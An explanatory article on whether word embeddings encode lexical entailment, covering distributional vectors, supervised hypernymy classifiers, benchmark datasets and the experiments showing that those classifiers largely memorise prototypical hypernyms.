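# Can word embeddings learn lexical entailment? Supervised hypernymy detection and the evidence for lexical memorisation

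## What is lexical entailment, and why might word vectors capture it?

Lexical entailment is the relation between two words when one implies the other, as "dog" implies "animal". The step from "a dog bit George" to "an animal attacked George" relies on two lexical entailments, one from "dog" to "animal" and one from "bit" to "attacked". Question-answering programs also need to recognise lexical entailment. To answer "Which mammal has a strong bite?", an example from *HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016), a program has to classify a jaguar as a mammal and rule out a crocodile.

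Hand-made dictionaries list many such pairs but far from all of them, so researchers in natural language processing have long tried to find the rest in ordinary text. Much of that work uses word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes from the contexts in which a word occurs. Researchers still dispute whether these vectors contain the entailment relation or only other information that helps a program score well on entailment tests.

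### Two senses of the term

In the strict sense, x entails y when x is a type of y. The specific word is called the hyponym and the category word the hypernym, so "dog" is a hyponym of "animal". *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora* (Hearst, 1992) counts x as a hyponym of y if native speakers accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y". The relation is transitive, so "poodle" entails "animal" because a poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal. It does not hold in reverse, since an animal is not a type of dog. Words that share a hypernym, such as "dog" and "cat", are co-hyponyms, and neither entails the other however similar they are.

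The looser sense includes other cases where x implies y. Flu implies fever because it causes fever, a coat implies warmth because coats are warm, and a car implies an engine because an engine is part of a car. The usual definition of this sense is based on substitution. *The Distributional Inclusion Hypotheses and Lexical Entailment* (Geffet and Dagan, 2005) says the relation holds if, in some contexts, one word can replace the other and a reader can still infer the original meaning. For example, a text about a "firm", an "automaker" or a "division" may answer a question about a "company", though only the automaker is a type of company.

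Turney and Mohammad (2014), in *Experiments with Three Approaches to Recognizing Lexical Entailment*, thought substitution too narrow a test. Glass implies something fragile, but the adjective "fragile" can't replace the noun "glass" in a sentence. They said that x entails y when a typical relation between the two words comes to mind and the meaning of that relation makes x imply y. They examined a taxonomy of 79 semantic relations and found an implication, in one or both directions, in 35. Only five of those 35 belong to the group that contains type-of pairs. Some of their judgements are generous, such as that a coast implies an ocean and an ocean implies a coast.

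The choice of definition greatly affects the labels. When Turney and Mohammad each labelled the same 100 pairs, about half counted as entailment under their own definition and about a quarter under substitution. Labels under their broader definition were also somewhat less reliable, as the two agreed on 81% of pairs, compared with 89% under substitution.

Papers use the term "lexical entailment" for both senses. Vulić and colleagues criticise this "dual and inconsistent use" and keep to the strict sense. They also class Turney and Mohammad's definition as based on substitution, an approach Turney and Mohammad had argued against. A good score on type-of pairs is therefore weak evidence about pairs like flu and fever.

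### WordNet and Hearst patterns

Most lists of true type-of pairs come from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that groups words with the same meaning into sets and arranges the noun sets in a hierarchy from specific to general. Each sense of a word has its own set, so "board" appears in one set with "plank" and in another with "committee". A program can find a noun's hypernyms by moving up the hierarchy. But WordNet's coverage is limited. Fewer than 20% of the entailments (in the looser sense) that Geffet and Dagan extracted from text had a matching link in WordNet.

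Hearst patterns are phrases that signal a type-of relation, such as "animals such as dogs" or "bruises, wounds and other injuries". An encyclopedia sentence that begins "The bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang" lets readers infer that a Bambara ndang is a kind of bow lute, even if they have only a vague idea of what a bow lute is. The evidence is precise but sparse, because both words have to appear together in one of these phrases. In 8.6 million words of encyclopedia text, Hearst found 7,067 sentences containing "such as", which yielded only 152 relations between unmodified nouns.

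### From counts to vectors

Word vectors avoid that bottleneck because the two words don't have to appear in the same sentence. The vectors are based on the distributional hypothesis, which linguists formulated in the 1950s, that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, illustrate it with "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word but sees it near "garlic", "rice" and "leaves" will guess that it is a leafy green.

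To make word vectors, a program counts how often other words appear within a few places of each word in a large body of text. The counts form a table with a row for each word and a column for each context word, and each row is already a word vector. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, "pie" occurs 442 times near "cherry" and 5 times near "digital", while "computer" occurs twice near "cherry" and 1,670 times near "digital".

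Raw counts favour contexts that are common everywhere, so most methods reweight them. The standard weight is positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), which compares how often a word w and a context c occur together with how often they would by chance:

PPMI(w, c) = max(0, log [P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c))])

Suppose a word makes up 1% of observations and a context makes up 2%. By chance, they would occur together in 0.02% of observations. If they actually occur together in 0.08%, the ratio is four and the weight is log 4, about 1.39. If a pair is rarer than chance, the logarithm is negative and the formula replaces it with zero. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg give the intuition that people easily think of "snow" as going with "Canada", but hardly ever think of "desert" as not going with it.

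The weighted table is large and mostly zeros. One that Turney and Mohammad used has 114,501 rows and 139,246 columns, with about 1.2% of the cells above zero. Singular value decomposition (SVD) shrinks the table M by first rewriting it as a product of three matrices, M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains "singular values" that measure how much each dimension contributes to the table. Keeping only the k largest singular values, where k is often 300, gives the closest approximation to M that k dimensions allow. The rows of UₖΣₖ then serve as shorter word vectors. Each dimension of these vectors combines many contexts, so no single number corresponds to a context such as "pie".

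Skip-gram, the method in the popular word2vec software, produces similar vectors without building the table. It gives every word and every context a short vector and adjusts the numbers as it processes the text, so that the dot product w · c (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) rises for pairs that occur in the text and falls for pairs that the program generates at random. Levy and Goldberg proved that, given enough dimensions, the best solution sets w · c equal to PMI(w, c) − log k, where PMI is the logarithm in the formula above and k is the number of random pairs per real one. In practice there are too few dimensions for an exact fit, and skip-gram gives frequent pairs more weight than SVD does, but both methods compress the same evidence about which words occur together. People usually call the short vectors embeddings. They remain basic material. *Speech and Language Processing*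 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives them a chapter in the volume on large language models, while PPMI and WordNet have moved to web appendices.

### Why similarity is not enough

The usual way to compare two word vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. When no entries are negative, the cosine ranges from 0, for words that share no contexts, to 1, for words that have the same contexts in the same proportions. The counts below are invented, and they are raw so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

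| | eats | vet | leash | rights | length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| cat | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| animal | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

For (dog, animal) the dot product is 16 + 8 + 2 + 0 = 26, and the cosine is 26 / (6 × 5), or 0.87. Reversing the pair only swaps the factors in each multiplication, so the cosine for (animal, dog) is also 0.87. Cosine is symmetric in this way for any two vectors. Dog entails animal but not the reverse, so no threshold on the cosine can accept the first pair and reject the second.

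A further problem is that the co-hyponym scores higher than the hypernym in the table, where the cosine of "dog" and "cat" is 28 / 30, or 0.93. The same happens with real vectors. Roller, Erk and Boleda (2014) point out in *Inclusive yet Selective* that the nearest neighbours of "dog" are typically words like "cat", "animal", "puppy", "tail" and "owner", each related to "dog" in a different way. In all three sets of vectors they tested, co-hyponyms had the highest cosine scores, ahead of hypernyms.

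### What a hypernym's contexts might look like

The table contains an asymmetry that cosine ignores. Every context of "dog" is also a context of "animal", but "animal" occurs with "rights" and "dog" does not. The distributional inclusion hypothesis generalises this pattern, holding that the contexts of a hyponym are largely included among those of its hypernym. Geffet and Dagan split the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that if x entails y, all the characteristic contexts of x should also occur with y. The second is the converse. They stated both claims for entailment in the looser sense, and for individual meanings of words, since "capital" meaning money has different contexts from "capital" meaning a city.

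Their test used about 200 pairs of similar nouns, each in both orders. Human judges had marked 113 of the ordered pairs as entailment, and 97 of these (86%) passed the inclusion check. Most of the failures came from words with several senses. The converse held less often, since only those 97 of the 139 pairs that passed were entailments (about 70%). That is far above the 28% of entailments in the whole sample, so inclusion is evidence of entailment, but pairs such as "valley" and "town" also pass because words from the same domain have overlapping contexts.

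In that experiment, Geffet and Dagan counted a context only if it stood in the right grammatical relation to the word. When they accepted any nearby word on the web instead, almost every word turned up with every other word's contexts. Many word vectors are also built from nearby words regardless of grammatical relation. Compressing the table with SVD adds another difficulty, because it makes practically every cell nonzero, as Turney and Mohammad note, and nobody can then check inclusion by looking for empty cells. If information about inclusion survives in an embedding, it has to be extracted another way.

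Another objection is linguistic. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, observe that people rarely write "the mammal arrested the thieves", although police officers are mammals. Writers choose the specific word when the context is specific, so many of a hyponym's contexts will be missing from its hypernym's vector.

A second idea is that category words occur in more general contexts. "Animal" occurs with "eat" and "move", which fit almost any creature, while "dog" occurs with "bark". Unlike inclusion, generality is a property of a single word. "Animal" is equally general whether it is paired with "dog" or "sofa", so a measure of generality can suggest which of two related words is the category but cannot show that they are related.

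### Three tasks and their scores

Researchers test for entailment in three ways. One is detection, which means deciding whether a pair stands in the relation at all, as (dog, animal) does and (dog, computer) does not. The formal definition in Vulić and colleagues counts the reversed pair (animal, dog) as positive, while some test sets count it as negative.

The direction task is to identify which word is the hypernym in a pair already known to be related. *Hearst Patterns Revisited* (Roller, Kiela and Nickel, 2018) tested this on pairs from BLESS, a standard benchmark, and counted an answer as correct only if the true order scored higher than the reverse. Cosine similarity had an accuracy of zero because it gives both orders the same score.

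Graded lexical entailment is the degree to which x is a type of y. On this view, football is a better example of a sport than chess. HyperLex provides human ratings of this degree.

Direction is usually a matter of plain accuracy, the share of answers that are right. The other common scores are these:

- F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of accepted pairs that are true and recall R is the share of true pairs that the system accepts.
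- Average precision ranks all pairs by score, takes the precision at the position of each true pair, and averages those values; it is 1 when every true pair comes first.
- Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the same pairs, here the system's and the human raters', and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

Average precision depends heavily on the share of true pairs in the dataset, because a random ranking scores roughly that share. This baseline is about 0.09 on the noun pairs of BLESS and 0.5 on a balanced set, so a score of 0.5 is well above chance on the BLESS nouns but no better than chance on a balanced set.

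Cosine similarity cannot show which of two words entails the other, and it is hard to tell from compressed vectors whether one word's contexts include the other's. A natural next step is to give both vectors to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, and let it find any signal they contain. Its score may still be misleading, because a classifier can score well by using a cue other than entailment, or score poorly because it fails to extract information that the vectors contain. Whether the vectors encode entailment and whether a classifier can extract it are therefore separate questions.

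## How do supervised methods decide entailment from two word vectors?

Supervised methods learn a rule from examples instead of using a hand-designed measure. Each example is a word pair (x, y), labelled 1 if x entails y, as in (dog, animal), and 0 if it does not. A program looks up the vectors of both words, combines them into one vector and gives it to a classifier, which returns a score. If the score is above a threshold, the program predicts entailment. To test the rule on new pairs, researchers keep some labelled pairs out of training and count how many the program gets right.

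### Turning two vectors into one input

The simplest way to combine two vectors is to join them end to end, as Baroni, Bernardi and colleagues (2012), in *Entailment above the word level in distributional semantics*, did. Later papers call this concat:

concat(x, y) = (x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)

Two vectors of 300 numbers give 600 inputs. Concat discards nothing, and the position of each number shows which word it came from.

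Another option is to subtract one vector from the other. Weeds, Clarke and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms*, tested this representation, called diff:

diff(x, y) = y − x = (y₁ − x₁, …, yₙ − xₙ)

When each number stands for a context, a positive difference marks a context that is more typical of y. Swapping the words reverses every sign, so diff, unlike cosine, distinguishes (dog, animal) from (animal, dog). But diff loses information because, as Weeds and colleagues note, a zero can mean that both words occur in a context to the same extent or that neither occurs in it.

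Baroni and colleagues had also tried subtraction and found it less successful than concat. Roller and colleagues got it to work by making three changes. They scaled each vector to length 1 before subtracting, added the squares of the differences as extra inputs, and used a linear classifier. Their own paper calls the result "Diff", but later papers call it Asym:

d = y/‖y‖ − x/‖x‖

Asym(x, y) = (d₁, …, dₙ, d₁², …, dₙ²)

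(They subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the signs of the weights on d.) The squares show how far apart the two words are on each dimension, whichever word has the higher number, so a classifier can count a large gap against a pair. This helps it reject unrelated words. Without the squares, accuracy on BLESS fell from 0.84 to 0.80.

For the invented counts of "dog" (4, 4, 2, 0) and "animal" (4, 2, 1, 2) used earlier, the three representations are:

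| Representation | Input for (dog, animal) |
|---|---|
| concat | 4, 4, 2, 0, 4, 2, 1, 2 |
| diff | 0, −2, −1, 2 |
| Asym | 0.13, −0.27, −0.13, 0.40, 0.02, 0.07, 0.02, 0.16 |

### From numbers to a decision

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w · z + b

Here z is the representation of the pair, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that true pairs tend to score above zero and false pairs below it. Logistic regression, which Roller and colleagues used with Asym, also converts the score s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so a score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half. Weeds and colleagues instead used a linear support vector machine, which sets the boundary to leave the widest gap between true and false pairs.

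Baroni and colleagues used a support vector machine with a cubic kernel, which lets it weigh combinations of inputs as well as single ones, for example the first number in x's vector multiplied by the first in y's. They conjectured that this was fundamental to their success, because the relation between the two words should matter more than each word's own properties.

Turney and Mohammad point out that any similarity measure becomes a yes-or-no classifier once it has a threshold. This is why cosine with a threshold is a common baseline. Raising the threshold makes the program accept fewer pairs, which usually improves precision and lowers recall.

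Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings*, learned a matrix Φ that maps a hyponym's vector x close to its hypernym's vector y. Training minimises the average of ‖Φx − y‖² over known true pairs, and the program accepts a new pair if Φx is close enough to y. A single matrix did not fit all pairs well because the offset y − x differs between kinds of pairs, such as animals and occupations. They therefore grouped the training pairs by offset and learned a separate matrix for each group. On a hand-labelled Chinese test set, the method reached an F1 of about 74%. It uses offsets only to group pairs and decides entailment by comparing Φx with y, although Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, list it under diff.

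### The six test sets

A classifier's score means little unless we know which false pairs it had to reject, because random pairs are easier to reject than co-hyponyms or reversed pairs.

Baroni and Lenci (2011) introduced BLESS in *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation*. They chose 200 concrete nouns in 17 classes, such as birds, tools and vehicles, and listed an average of 6.7 hypernyms for each, along with co-hyponyms and parts. The hypernyms of "robin" range from "animal" to the technical "passerine". For the random pairs, they drew words about as frequent as the related ones, and kept a pair only if at least two crowdworkers saw it and all of them judged it unrelated. Baroni and Lenci wanted to find out which relations a set of vectors favours, and researchers only later used BLESS to train classifiers.

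Two other sets take their type-of pairs from WordNet. Baroni and colleagues followed the WordNet hierarchy upwards from the first sense of each noun, dropped 20 very broad hypernyms such as "entity", and checked the remaining pairs by hand. They reversed a third of the true pairs to make false ones and made the remaining false pairs by shuffling words. Later descriptions often leave out the reversed pairs. For example, Roller and Erk (2016) call the set LEDS in *Relations such as Hypernymy* and describe it as containing only type-of and random pairs. For the other set, Weeds and colleagues allowed each word to appear at most once as x and at most once as y, and used no random pairs.

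The remaining three sets cover entailment in the looser sense. Kotlerman and colleagues (2010) used pairs of distributionally similar nouns that three judges had labelled by the substitution test, with at least 90% agreement between any two. Turney and Mohammad started from pairs that crowdworkers had written as examples of the 79 relations in the taxonomy. They removed the ten lowest-rated pairs from each relation, added every pair in reverse, and gave all pairs in a relation the same label. According to Levy and colleagues, 77% of the true pairs in this set are not type-of pairs.

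Levy, Dagan and Goldberger (2014) built the medical set from whole statements. If "aspirin relieves headaches" entails "drugs relieve headaches", they label the pair (aspirin, drug) as entailment too, because the statements differ only in that noun. The set includes pairs for which entailment holds only in some contexts, such as "hospital" and "doctor".

| Test set | Pairs | True pairs | Source of true pairs | False pairs |
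|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 14,547 | 1,337 | Hypernyms of 200 concrete nouns | Co-hyponyms, parts and random nouns |
| Baroni 2012 (LEDS) | 2,770 | 1,385 | WordNet | Reversed and shuffled true pairs |
| Weeds 2014 | 2,564 | 1,282 | WordNet | Reversed pairs and co-hyponyms, in equal numbers |
| Kotlerman 2010 | 3,772 | 1,068 | Similar nouns that judges accepted | Similar nouns that judges rejected |
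| Turney and Mohammad 2014 | 2,308 | 1,154 | Crowdworkers' examples of entailing relations | Examples of other relations, including reversed pairs |
| Levy 2014 (medical) | 12,602 | 945 | Nouns from statements that entail each other | Nouns from statements that do not |

Papers differ in how many pairs they use from the same dataset. Levy and colleagues used 2,940 of the Kotlerman pairs and 1,692 of the Turney and Mohammad pairs, while Roller and Erk used 2,188 of the Turney and Mohammad pairs. Two scores reported on the same dataset may therefore come from different pairs.

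### Why the results looked like success

Baroni and colleagues avoided most of the labelling by training on adjective-noun phrases. Nearly every such phrase entails its noun, as "big cat" entails "cat", so they could collect 1,246 true pairs this way. Shuffling the nouns gave them 1,244 false pairs such as (big cat, dog). When they tested the classifier on the 2,770 noun pairs, it got 69.3% right, compared with 57.6% for cosine with a threshold and 53.3% for a rule that predicts entailment whenever x is rarer than y. The classifier came close to the 70.4% of balAPinc, an inclusion measure that Kotlerman and colleagues had designed to detect entailment.

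This was good evidence that something general carried over from phrases to words. After shuffling, each noun in the y position appears about equally often in true and false training pairs, so memorising individual nouns would have helped the classifier very little.

Training on the noun pairs themselves raised accuracy to 88.6% under ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the pairs into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. This higher figure is harder to interpret because the 2,770 pairs contain only 1,016 different words in the y position, so many of the test words will also have appeared in training.

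Roller and colleagues guarded against this by removing from training, for each BLESS noun they tested, every pair that contained any word in the test set. Asym still reached an accuracy of 0.84 on BLESS and 0.85 on LEDS, compared with 0.46 and 0.50 for always guessing the most common label. Concat reached 0.76 and 0.81 with the same vectors. Asym did nearly as well with two other kinds of vectors, whereas the inclusion measures they tried separated hypernyms from co-hyponyms with only one kind.

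The BLESS score, however, measures how well a classifier sorts pairs into four relations: hypernyms, co-hyponyms, parts and random words. Only 9% of the pairs are hypernyms, so a classifier could miss all of them and still score 0.91 if it got everything else right.

One explanation for why Asym worked was that each signed difference measures how far one dimension fits the inclusion hypothesis, and training determines which dimensions count. Roller and colleagues tested this idea with invCL, a measure that is high when y's contexts include x's but not the reverse. On the full vectors of 20,000 contexts, its average precision for hypernyms was 0.18. This rose to 0.58 when they kept only 500 contexts selected by the classifier's weights, but stayed close to 0.18 when they kept 500 random contexts. They concluded that inclusion holds, but only on relevant dimensions.

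The chosen contexts were fairly specific to BLESS. Of the 500, 250 were supposed to be typical of hypernyms. Of these, 152 were words associated with animals, vegetables or artefacts, such as "extinct" and "repair", and only 49 were general terms. Roller and colleagues thought these contexts were unlikely to be typical of hypernyms in general.

Turney and Mohammad compared x and y with 2,086 common words and used the difference in similarity for each common word r, cos(x, r) − cos(y, r), as an input. "Dog" and "animal" should be about equally similar to "life", for example, but "table" and "animal" should not. Across the Kotlerman set, LEDS and their own set, this method was significantly better than concat or balAPinc in some cases and never significantly worse.

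### Early warnings

When Roller and colleagues let test words appear in training (in different pairs), concat scored 0.98 on BLESS and Asym scored 0.90. When they kept test words out of training, concat fell to 0.76 and Asym to 0.84. They took this to mean that concat was "memorizing, rather than learning the hypernymy relation".

A fall like this doesn't prove memorisation on its own, because removing shared words also removes useful training data. For example, to test a classifier fairly on "robin" in BLESS, Weeds and colleagues had to drop every training pair containing "robin" or any word paired with it in the test set, which left the classifier with almost no information about that domain.

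The other check by Weeds and colleagues is more convincing. On a balanced set of 1,976 pairs drawn from BLESS, their classifiers first scored over 95%. They then replaced each word's vector with 1,000 random numbers, and the scores did not change significantly. A random vector identifies a word but contains no information about how it is used, so the classifiers must have been learning from which words appeared in which training pairs. Once they kept test words out of the BLESS training pairs, classifiers using random vectors scored no more than 52% on either this set or their WordNet set.

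Real vectors still did better than that, so they did contain something useful about unseen words. But Weeds and colleagues had also trained a classifier that saw only y's vector and knew nothing about x:

| Method | Accuracy on BLESS pairs | Accuracy on WordNet pairs |
|---|---|---|
| diff | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| concat | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| y alone | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Accept if y has more contexts than x | 0.56 | 0.70 |
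| Most frequent label | 0.54 | 0.50 |

On the BLESS pairs, using y alone worked as well as diff and better than concat, even though concat includes the whole y vector. On the WordNet pairs, diff scored 25 points above chance and y alone scored 19 above. The untrained rule that counts contexts scored only five points below diff.

Turney and Mohammad noticed a different weakness in concat. Every word entails itself, but concat can reliably recognise this only if the training data include a similar word paired with itself, even though anyone comparing the two words would see that they are the same.

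Weeds and colleagues suggested that general words share certain features whatever their topic, and believed their classifiers had learned characteristics that carry over to new words. But Levy and colleagues concluded in 2015 that the classifiers had learned which words tend to be categories, not whether one word entails another.

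## What is lexical memorisation, and how was it demonstrated?

Lexical memorisation means learning that a particular word in a particular position predicts the label, regardless of the other word in the pair. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan, 2016) gives an example. If the training set contains (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), all labelled true, a classifier may learn to accept any pair with "animal" as the second word. It will then correctly accept (rabbit, animal) but also wrongly accept (sofa, animal). A test set with many pairs like (rabbit, animal) and few like (sofa, animal) will not expose the mistake.

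Levy and colleagues named lexical memorisation in their 2015 paper and also described a broader shortcut. They used the term "prototypical hypernym" for a word, such as "animal", that looks like a category whatever word it is paired with. A classifier can learn to recognise such words from their vectors, even if they were not in the training set. If "device" was a category in training, then "appliance", which has a similar vector, will probably look like one too. Pure memorisation fails on "appliance" because the classifier never saw that word in training.

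Later papers often treat the two shortcuts as one, but they need different tests. Keeping test words out of training prevents memorisation, but a classifier can still do well by recognising category words. Levy and colleagues therefore ran three experiments. The first measured how well a classifier could do by memorisation alone, the second prevented memorisation, and the third tested whether the classifiers used the match between x and y.

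### Vectors, datasets and classifiers

Levy and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on one kind of vector, so they built nine kinds from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. They used three definitions of context:

- the five words on either side of the target word;
- the two words on either side, each marked with its position, so that "the" just before "cat" is a different context from "the" just after it;
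- the words grammatically connected to the target word.

For each definition they made PPMI vectors, SVD vectors and skip-gram vectors.

They tested these on five datasets, all the earlier ones except the Weeds set. They used logistic regression and support vector machines as classifiers, and represented each pair as concat, diff, the vector of x alone, or the vector of y alone. This gave 36 combinations of vector and input for each dataset, not counting the choice of classifier. Levy and colleagues also reported that preliminary runs with different software and a different corpus gave the same negative results.

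### How far the identity of y goes

In the first experiment, Levy and colleagues split each dataset at random, with 70% of the pairs for training, 5% for tuning and 25% for testing. A word could appear in both the training and test sets, as long as the pairs differed.

They then trained a classifier that knew only which word was in the y position. Its input was a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for y and a 0 for everything else. Such a list contains no information about meaning, so "animal" is no closer to "mammal" than to "sofa", and x does not appear in it at all. The score for a pair is therefore just one learned number for y plus a constant:

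s = w_y + b

Logistic regression with no penalty on large weights sets this score so that the predicted probability equals the proportion of training pairs with that y that are true. If "animal" was in the y position in 20 training pairs and 19 of them were true, the classifier gives every new pair ending in "animal" a probability of 95%. The classifier can only memorise because it works as a lookup table, with one probability for each y.

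For comparison, Levy and colleagues trained a second classifier that had both the same list and the word vectors. The first two columns of scores below are their F1 results. The last column is the F1 of a program that accepts every pair. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share p of true pairs, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p), calculated here from the full datasets.

| Test set | Identity of y only | Identity of y plus word vectors | Accept every pair |
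|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.17 |
| Baroni 2012 (LEDS) | 0.638 | 0.802 | 0.67 |
| Kotlerman 2010 | 0.346 | 0.437 | 0.44 |
| Turney and Mohammad 2014 | 0.644 | 0.747 | 0.67 |
| Levy 2014 (medical) | 0.302 | 0.370 | 0.14 |

On BLESS the word vectors added nothing, because the hypernym pairs repeat a small set of y words. In the portion that Shwartz and colleagues used for *Hypernyms under Siege*, 1,185 hypernym pairs share only 129 different y words, or about nine pairs per word. Many of these are general words such as "animal" and "object", while the false pairs in BLESS mostly end in co-hyponyms, parts or random nouns. A classifier that has seen "animal" in a few training pairs can therefore label the other "animal" pairs correctly from that word alone.

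The lookup table works less well on the Baroni set, which has fewer than three pairs per y word. The same category word can also appear in both true and false pairs, because most of the false pairs are shuffled true ones. Turney and Mohammad noticed that a few words recur many times in this set and in the Kotlerman set, but both sets repeat words far less than BLESS does.

Across the five datasets, the lookup table's F1 was between 79% and 100% of the fuller classifier's. Levy and colleagues noted that the gap was under ten points on the three larger sets, and took this to mean that much of the classifiers' success came from memorisation.

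The last column makes scores of this kind harder to interpret. Sanchez Carmona and Riedel (2017), in *How Well Can We Predict Hypernyms from Word Embeddings?*, warn that accepting every pair already gives an F1 of 66% on a balanced dataset. The lookup table scored below that baseline on three of the five sets, and on the Kotlerman set the fuller classifier did not beat it either. F1 does not count correctly rejected pairs, so a classifier can fall below this baseline and still be more accurate overall. But it makes little sense to say that memorisation explains most of a score that a program could get by accepting every pair. The evidence for memorisation is overwhelming on BLESS, fairly good on the medical set, and weak on the other three.

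The experiment shows that memorising words is enough for most of the score, but it doesn't quite show that a classifier with only word vectors gets its score that way. The random-vector test by Weeds and colleagues provides some evidence that it does, at least for BLESS.

### Testing on words that were not in training

For the second experiment, Levy and colleagues used what later papers call a lexical split. They randomly divided the vocabulary into training words and test words, then kept only the pairs whose two words were in the same set. For example, if "cow" was a test word and "animal" was a training word, they discarded the pair (cow, animal).

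When each word is equally likely to be assigned to the training or test set, a quarter of the pairs will have two training words, a quarter will have two test words, and the other half will be mixed and have to be discarded. Levy and colleagues did lose about half of their pairs this way. Sanchez Carmona and Riedel, who reused the resulting datasets, list 539 pairs for the Turney and Mohammad set and 739 for the Kotlerman set. A classifier that uses PPMI vectors, which have many thousands of dimensions, therefore has far more weights to set than examples to learn from.

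The lookup table from the first experiment is useless here because it contains none of the y words in the test set, so any success must come from the vectors. Levy and colleagues compared three methods on each dataset: the best supervised method, the best classifier given only y's vector, and cosine similarity with a threshold tuned on the validation pairs.

On four of the five datasets, using y alone came within five points of the best supervised method, so adding x hardly helped. This matches what Weeds and colleagues had found on BLESS, but Levy and colleagues saw it across several datasets and with many kinds of vectors. They concluded that the classifiers were not using most of the information in x.

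Cosine beat every supervised method on two of the five datasets, even though it ignores the direction of entailment and needs no training beyond the choice of a threshold. This is a poor result for the classifiers, but not a very impressive one for cosine, because a threshold low enough to accept every pair automatically gives the F1 in the last column of the table, which is 0.67 on a balanced set.

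Two features of the design probably made the supervised methods look worse than necessary. One is the shortage of training data. In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz and colleagues kept about 70% of the pairs and used roughly 90% of those for training, and performance did not fall dramatically. The other is the choice of validation pairs, which are used to choose settings such as how heavily to penalise large weights. Levy and colleagues took these pairs from the training side, so the pairs contained words the classifier had already seen. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan noticed that this favours settings that encourage memorisation and do poorly on a test set of new words. They gave the validation set a separate vocabulary in their own lexical split. Cosine should be less affected because it has only one threshold to tune and no words to memorise.

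These objections affect the comparison with cosine more than the comparison with y alone, because y alone had the same small training sets and the same validation pairs. But the result for y alone has its own limitation. If almost every test pair ending in a category word is true, a classifier that compares x with y and one that ignores x will give nearly the same answers, so we can't distinguish them by their scores. Distinguishing them requires false test pairs that end in a category word.

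Keeping training and test words apart has since become a common precaution. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, still discuss the risk that shared words inflate the scores of classifiers trained on language models' internal vectors.

### Crossed pairs

The third experiment supplied those false pairs. Levy and colleagues took the true pairs in the test set, T⁺, and listed all the words in the x position and all the words in the y position. They then combined every x with every y and removed the combinations that were in T⁺:

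X = {x : (x, y) ∈ T⁺}

Y = {y : (x, y) ∈ T⁺}

S = (X × Y) \ T⁺

S consists of crossed pairs, which join the x of one true pair to the y of another, such as (banana, animal). Both words suit their positions, since a banana is a typical specific thing and "animal" is a typical category, but the pair is false because a banana is not an animal.

S grows quickly, so Levy and colleagues tested the classifiers on a sample of it. They compared two numbers:

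recall = share of T⁺ that the classifier accepts

match error = share of S that the classifier accepts

A classifier that has learned entailment should have high recall and a match error near zero. If it only checks whether one word looks like a specific thing and the other like a category, it should accept true pairs and crossed pairs at about the same rate.

As a small example, suppose the true pairs are (dog, animal), (cat, animal), (cow, animal), (banana, fruit) and (rifle, weapon). The five x words and three y words form 15 combinations, of which five are true and ten are crossed. The table compares three rules a classifier might follow.

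| Rule | Recall | Match error |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if x is a type of y | 5/5 = 1.0 | 0/10 = 0 |
| Accept if y is "animal", "fruit" or "weapon" | 5/5 = 1.0 | 10/10 = 1.0 |
| Accept if y is "animal" or "fruit" | 4/5 = 0.8 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

Levy and colleagues plotted match error against recall for all their configurations and datasets, and fitted a line:

match error = 0.935 × recall

A classifier on this line that accepts 80% of the true pairs also accepts about 75% of the crossed ones. A classifier that checked whether x fits y would have a multiplier close to zero.

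Even the small shortfall from 1 is not evidence that the classifiers compared the two words. The third rule in the table does not use x, yet its match error is lower than its recall. "Animal" is the y of three of the five true pairs but only two of the ten crossed pairs, so a rule that accepts "animal" but not "weapon" accepts a larger share of the true pairs than of the crossed pairs. The same can happen in real datasets, where a few popular categories account for many of the true pairs.

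The line alone doesn't show that the classifiers had learned to recognise categories, because random guessing would also accept both kinds of pairs equally often. But the classifiers were not guessing, since the y-only classifier that Weeds and colleagues trained had scored well above chance on BLESS pairs, even with new words. The classifiers could reject many false pairs, but not those where y was a plausible category.

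Levy and colleagues assumed that all crossed pairs were false and did not check them by hand, but some will be true by accident. For example, crossing (dog, animal) with (cat, mammal) produces (dog, mammal), which counts as an error if the dataset doesn't list it. This must raise the match error somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a figure so close to recall, because many crossed pairs are clearly false, like (banana, animal). A more serious limitation is that one line summarises the results of many classifiers, so a few of them may have done better than it indicates.

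Shwartz and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller scale in *Hypernyms under Siege*, with much the same result. They took their best classifier for separating hypernyms from random nouns in BLESS, which used concat, and added 139 crossed pairs such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon) to the test set. The classifier wrongly classified 121 of them (87%) as hypernym pairs. Its average precision over the 100 highest-ranked pairs fell from 0.995 to 0.575.

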